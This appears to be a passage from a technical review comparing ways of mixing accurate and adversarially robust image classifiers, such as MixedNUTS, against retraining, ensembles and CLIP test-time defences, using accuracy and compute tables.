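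Randomized smoothing avoids this problem if the program transforms the logits of each noisy copy before averaging. The result is still an average of probabilities under Gaussian noise, so the smoothing formula and the direct calculation both apply, however steep the transformation is. The user only has to compute the new averages and check clean accuracy again, since the class with the highest average may change. If the program transforms the averages instead, the result is no longer a Gaussian average, and neither calculation applies without modification.

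The fitting algorithm could also use certified margins instead of attacked ones. For each combination of s, p and c, the user would calculate the smallest lead possible under any perturbation within the chosen radius, then set α so that a share β of the correctly classified images with certificates keep the required margin. On the images used for fitting, β would then be a proven minimum rather than a target, apart from sampling error. A program could test all 512 combinations without running the network again if it stored the logits, which take up 100 million numbers for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 noisy copies each.

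## Deciding between mixing, retraining and other combinations

A user who doesn't need a certificate can judge a mixture by its measured accuracy and the compute it requires. The main alternative is to train a better robust network. Most other ways to combine networks also involve some training.

### Mixing compared with TRADES

TRADES requires training a new network to change the balance between accuracy and robustness, whereas a mixture only needs a different weight. Bai and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 with only WideResNet-34-10 networks. They used the published TRADES network, which was trained with 1/λ = 6, and trained three more with 1/λ set to 0 (equivalent to ordinary training), 0.1 and 0.3.

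They then mixed the networks with settings 0 and 6, using a fixed weight, so the mixture's curve meets the TRADES curve at both ends. In between, the mixture was clearly more accurate under 20-step PGD than TRADES at the same clean accuracy. The TRADES curve comes from only four networks, none with a setting between 0.3 and 6, so its exact shape is uncertain.

For MixedNUTS, Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the same two end networks. They attacked the mixtures with their adapted AutoAttack, which removes the main doubt about the PGD results. They traced the MixedNUTS curve by setting β, the share of robust accuracy to keep, to 1, 0.96, 0.93, 0.8 and 0. Both kinds of mixture had a much better trade-off than TRADES, and MixedNUTS had the best.

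A mixture is about twice as large as either of its networks, which might explain its advantage. To check this, Bai and colleagues trained a larger TRADES network with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation as MixedNUTS. It was no better than the original TRADES network on clean or attacked images. But they kept the original training settings, and they suggest that the schedule probably didn't suit the larger network. The test therefore shows only that a larger network doesn't help under those settings. With a more suitable schedule, it might still match the mixture. Bai and colleagues argue that finding such a schedule would be slow and unpredictable, but that doesn't tell us how accurate the larger network could become.

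### Other training methods and better data

Instance-adaptive adversarial training (IAAT) uses a different attack radius for each training image. Bai and colleagues trained an IAAT network with the same architecture, and it reached 89.19% accuracy on clean images and 53.73% under 20-step PGD. The curve for fixed mixing passes through the same point, so mixing matches IAAT there.

The advantage of mixing is that the user can adjust the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. At about 92.5% clean and 50% robust accuracy, the mixture makes 31% fewer clean errors than IAAT, but its robust accuracy is 6 to 7% lower. Properly learned smoothening, which averages a network's weights during training and smooths its logits, gave a similar trade-off, although Bai and colleagues took its scores from the original paper rather than rerunning it.

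This comparison used only PGD. AutoAttack may lower the mixture and IAAT by different amounts, so the tie might not hold.

Better training data has improved robust networks far more than any of these adjustments. Bai and colleagues list several CIFAR-10 networks trained with TRADES, and the table also includes their own mixture.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
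| TRADES | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| TRADES with extra unlabelled images | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| TRADES with images from a diffusion model | 92.23% | 66.58% |
| TRADES with images from a newer diffusion model | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adaptive smoothing, using the network above | 95.23% | 68.06% |

Extra training images raised both clean and robust accuracy, whereas mixing raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. A mixture gets nearly all its robustness from its robust classifier, so mixing the first network in the table with a standard one could not reach 65.88% robust accuracy.

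The same effect appears on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS with the newer robust model beat adaptive smoothing with the older one on both clean and robust accuracy. The first step is therefore to find or train the best robust network available, and the second is to mix. Bai and colleagues likewise describe mixing as an add-on to better training.

### Running cost

A mixture has to run both networks on every image. The averaging and the logit transformation add almost no computation, so the total is about the sum of the two networks' computation. Bai and colleagues report it in GFLOPs, or billions of arithmetic operations, per image.

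| Dataset | Standard model | Robust model | MixedNUTS | Increase over robust model | Parameters, robust model | Parameters, MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.0 | 121.0 | 151.0 | 25% | 267 million | 500 million |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 77.6 | 107.6 | 39% | 267 million | 500 million |
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 68.1 | 136.9 | 101% | 198 million | 395 million |

The increase depends on how much computation the standard model needs relative to the robust one. On CIFAR-10, the standard ResNet-152 needs a quarter of the robust model's computation. On ImageNet, the two models need almost the same amount, so the total doubles. Memory nearly doubles on all three datasets, because the ResNet-152 has almost as many parameters as the robust CIFAR models even though it needs much less computation per image.

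These percentages apply to someone who already runs the robust model. Someone who runs only the standard model would need 5.0 times as much computation on CIFAR-10, 3.6 times as much on CIFAR-100 and 2.0 times as much on ImageNet. Most of the increase on CIFAR would come with any large robust network, mixed or not.

Adaptive smoothing needs more computation and more parameters because it adds a third network. With the same two CIFAR-100 models, it has 567 million parameters and uses 117.3 GFLOPs, 51% more computation than the robust model alone.

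With enough hardware, the two networks in a fixed mixture can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slower one. With MixedNUTS, a program can also run the robust classifier first and call the standard one only when the transformed margin falls below the threshold, without changing any prediction. This saves little on CIFAR because the standard model needs little computation. On ImageNet it could save almost half the computation if most margins are above the threshold, but images with margins below it would take longer because the networks would run one after the other.

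### Other ways to combine networks

The alternatives differ in how much training they need and how many networks they run for each image.

| Method | Extra training | Networks run per image | Changing the balance later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixing or MixedNUTS | None | 2 | Change the weight or repeat the search |
| Adaptive smoothing | A mixing network | 3 | Shift the mixing network's output |
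| Averaging weights | Usually fine-tuning from a shared start | 1 | Average again with other proportions |
| Distillation from two teachers | A new network | 1 | Train again |
| Ensemble of robust models | Several robust networks | Often 3 | Usually train again |
| Random choice between two models | None | 1 | Change the odds |

Weight averaging merges two networks into one by averaging their matching parameters. The merged network takes no more compute to run than either original. Researchers call such averages model soups, and Croce and colleagues applied them to adversarial robustness in 2023. Cai and colleagues (2023) proposed a related idea, robust weight signatures, which treats robustness as a patch to a model's weights. Bai and colleagues point out that such methods generally need networks with the same architecture and starting weights.

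To see why, suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units, and outputs ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). A second network computes the same function but has its hidden units in the opposite order. If we average their weights, both hidden units compute ReLU(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂), and the output weights of +1 and −1 average to 0. The averaged network therefore outputs 0 for every input, whereas averaging the two networks' outputs would preserve the original function.

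If two networks have nearly the same weights, averaging the weights gives almost the same result as averaging the outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the weights. *Generalist++* (2025) uses a bound of this form. It trains one learner on clean images and another on attacked ones, and combines their weights at intervals during training, in proportions set by a single number. This helps keep the learners close together. Weight averaging cannot combine the ResNet-152 and WideResNet-70-16 that MixedNUTS uses on CIFAR-100, because their parameters don't correspond.

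Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate existing ones. With two teachers, the student can learn from the accurate teacher on clean images and from the robust teacher on attacked ones. Bai and colleagues describe one such method, by Zhao and colleagues (2023), as having impressive results but a long training time. The extra training could be worthwhile for anyone who expects to classify a very large number of images, because each image then goes through one network instead of two.

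*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also uses one network but gives it two classifiers. One is a fully connected layer, which makes fine distinctions but is easier to attack. The other compares an image's features with a prototype, or typical example, of each class. At first, the prototypes for each batch of images came from the fully connected layer's predictions, but this defence was not genuinely robust. The final method mixes in prototypes accumulated throughout training, so it can't be added to two models that are already trained.

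#### Ensembles of robust models

Most earlier ensembles combined several networks that were all designed to be robust. According to theory that Bai and colleagues cite, such an ensemble benefits from wide margins and from members with different gradients and different second-ranked classes. A change to the input that fools one member may not fool others whose gradients differ. If an attack does fool several members, their votes may be spread over several wrong classes because their second-ranked classes differ.

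*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports that in early tests by Strauss and colleagues, every type of ensemble did better on adversarial inputs than single classifiers. But the attacks used only one step or a few, and were much weaker than AutoAttack.

These ensembles do not remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In *Learning from Peers* (2025), several networks train together on CIFAR-10, and two training parameters set the balance. Setting them to 5 and 1 gave a clean accuracy of 89.14%, and swapping the values gave the best robustness. An ensemble like this could be the robust half of a mixture, but all its networks would have to run.

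#### Random and calibrated combinations

Choosing one of the two models at random for each image takes less compute than mixing but gives a poor balance between clean and robust accuracy. If it matched the clean accuracy of MixedNUTS on CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy would be only about 22%, or slightly more if some attacks cannot fool both models at once. Other random ensembles add noise or vary the network in more elaborate ways, which makes them hard to test.

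Kumar and colleagues (2022) combined an accurate and a robust classifier in calibrated ensembles. Bai and colleagues explain that these ensembles deal with ordinary changes in the data, such as photographs from a new source, and not with attacks. Once both models are calibrated, the more reliable one should have more influence on the prediction for each image.

An attacker can defeat this arrangement by making the standard classifier almost certain of a wrong label, because calibration on ordinary images does not ensure reliable confidence under attack. MixedNUTS avoids this problem by discarding the standard classifier's confidence and giving the robust classifier more than half the weight.

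### Defences for CLIP at prediction time

Many recent defences that need no retraining protect CLIP. To classify an image, this model compares the image's features with those of a short text description of each class and picks the closest match. It can therefore use a new list of classes without further training. Attacks reduce its accuracy to almost zero on many datasets.

Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP's image encoder can be resource-intensive and may lower clean accuracy, according to *Beyond False Stability* (2026). The survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes adversarial fine-tuning from test-time adaptation, which updates parameters while the model is in use, and from training-free defences, which leave parameters unchanged. Fixed mixing and MixedNUTS also leave parameters unchanged.

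One training-free defence is TTC, the counterattack in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025). Before classifying an image, TTC adds its own small perturbation to move the image's features as far as possible from their starting point.

Other methods first estimate whether an image needs correcting, much as the mixing network does in adaptive smoothing. *TTP* (2025) adds padding around the image and measures how much its features change. If the change suggests an attack, it adjusts the padding and combines several predictions. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) measures how much more the features move under strong noise than under weak noise, and uses the result to set the strength of the correction. A separate test leaves the image alone if CLIP's probabilities stay stable under slight spatial changes. Unlike adaptive smoothing, ReACT-CLIP trains no network to make these decisions.

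*FPT-Noise* (2025) reports raising average accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.07% to 56.86% while lowering clean accuracy by only 1.1 points. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares eight defences, including its own. Each cell below gives clean and then robust accuracy for plain CLIP and five of these defences.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a defence | 93.4% / 1.1% | 65.0% / 0.1% | 68.1% / 0.6% |
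| R-TPT, which updates the text prompts for each image | 90.2% / 82.1% | 65.7% / 58.3% | 71.2% / 60.0% |
| Hedge Defense, which perturbs the image to raise the loss over all classes | 92.1% / 40.5% | 67.9% / 26.7% | 66.4% / 10.1% |
| TTE, which averages over transformed copies | 92.3% / 47.0% | 72.9% / 37.9% | 71.5% / 32.4% |
| TTC, the counterattack | 94.1% / 18.4% | 71.0% / 7.0% | 54.7% / 35.8% |
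| The method of *Backdoor as Probe* | 93.2% / 53.7% | 62.3% / 28.6% | 65.9% / 60.7% |

These robust accuracies are not comparable with those of the mixtures. R-TPT reaches 58.3% on CIFAR-100, almost 16 points above the robust model in MixedNUTS, even though that model was adversarially trained. The gap is more likely due to a weaker attack than to a better defence. Some of the tests in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, for example, use 10-step PGD with a radius of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR radius.

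The attacker's knowledge also matters. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the counterattack. It describes how an attacker who did know could include the counterattack in the attack's objective and perhaps break the defence. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) likewise says that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed around them.

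*ATAC* (2025) goes further than most papers by testing its own defence and TTC against attacks tailored to each. One attack triggers ATAC's correction step while raising the loss of the whole system. Tests like this should be standard, given the inflated scores that Croce and colleagues found in 2022.

For now, these methods are a reasonable extra layer of protection for someone who uses CLIP and has no robust classifier, but they do not replace one. CLIP could also be the standard classifier in a mixture, although Bai and colleagues did not test this. If the list of classes is fixed, any robust classifier for those classes could be paired with it. If the list keeps changing, an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP would be a better choice, since both models could use the same descriptions of the new classes. Fixed mixing would then be simpler than MixedNUTS, whose fitted parameters depend partly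 on the number of classes.

### Use beyond image classification

Bai and colleagues motivate fixed mixing with the control of safety-critical systems, but they test it only on image classification. The method does not depend on images, because the margin condition requires only two models that output probabilities for the same classes and a defined set of changes the attacker can make. For a text classifier, that set might be all replacements of up to three words with synonyms. Someone would still have to check the robust text classifier's margins.

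A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so one could apply the formula to each pixel separately. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* studies combinations of segmentation models under attack. It also describes an earlier "mixture of robust experts" in which some experts are for clean images, some are adversarially trained, and some are for artificial fog and snow. That design is closer to adaptive smoothing than to MixedNUTS because it has experts for different conditions.

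*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a related method to protect language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model produce harmful material. It takes a weighted average of two detectors' logits. The best pairs combined an external classifier with a probe, a small classifier that uses the language model's internal activity as input. Combining two external classifiers helped much less, probably because they relied on similar signals.

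This differs from mixing a standard and a robust classifier, since both detectors have the same job and neither is a standard model that an attacker can easily fool. Averaging logits would also be riskier with a standard and a robust classifier, because logits have no upper limit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* chose the weight for each pair on the same test set it used to measure attack success, so the gains may be slightly too high. It also tested a cascade in which only some inputs reach the second stage. The cascade was more robust than a small classifier alone and reduced compute by a factor of 100.

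### Choosing by situation

MixedNUTS is the best starting point if both models are fixed and there are enough labelled images to fit it. Fixed mixing is the simplest option, but it gives a somewhat worse balance between accuracy and robustness.

If memory is limited, mixing is a poor choice because it nearly doubles the number of parameters, and a smaller robust network may be better. *Two is Better than One* (2025) lists a robust CIFAR-10 network with 11.2 million parameters and several pruned versions with half as many. One, pruned with a method called HARP, ran 1.34 times as fast and lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy and 1.1 points under AutoAttack. If computation per image is limited, a standard classifier that needs little computation keeps the overhead of mixing down, and the MixedNUTS shortcut avoids running that classifier on every image. Distillation makes sense when one long training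 run is feasible but every later prediction must use little computation.

Someone who needs a certificate should start with a single certified model, such as a randomized smoothing classifier, possibly with a denoiser. Mixing is worth adding only if uncertified accuracy on ordinary images matters too.

Mixing has a clear advantage when the balance may have to change after deployment. An operator could store one setting for normal use and a more robust one for when attacks seem likely, and switch between them immediately. Bai and colleagues write that adjustable training methods need a new model for each setting, but at least one method they cite does not. *Once-for-all Adversarial Training* (Wang and colleagues, 2020) trains one network whose balance the user can change at prediction time. It is a good alternative for anyone willing to train it, because it avoids running two large models.

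Mixing helps little if the robust model's accuracy is already close to the standard model's. MixedNUTS recovered between 35% and 49% of the gap in clean accuracy on its three datasets, so with a gap of 2 points, mixing would probably gain less than 1 point, while reducing robustness somewhat and requiring a second model. Bunzel still finds a substantial gap on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

A simple calculation can settle borderline cases. If mixing raises clean accuracy by G and lowers robust accuracy by L, and a mistake under attack does w times as much harm as an ordinary one, then mixing reduces the total harm from mistakes when the share of inputs that attackers alter is below G/(G + wL). The table applies this rule to the MixedNUTS results, with the robust model alone as the baseline.

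| Dataset | Extra computation | Highest share of attacked inputs, w = 1 | Highest share of attacked inputs, w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 59% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39% | 90% | 31% |
| ImageNet | 101% | 71% | 11% |

On CIFAR-100, mixing is worthwhile even when attacks are common and have serious consequences. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it is worthwhile only if attacks are fairly rare or their consequences are mild. On ImageNet, the user must also be willing to double the computation to gain about 2.6 points of clean accuracy.
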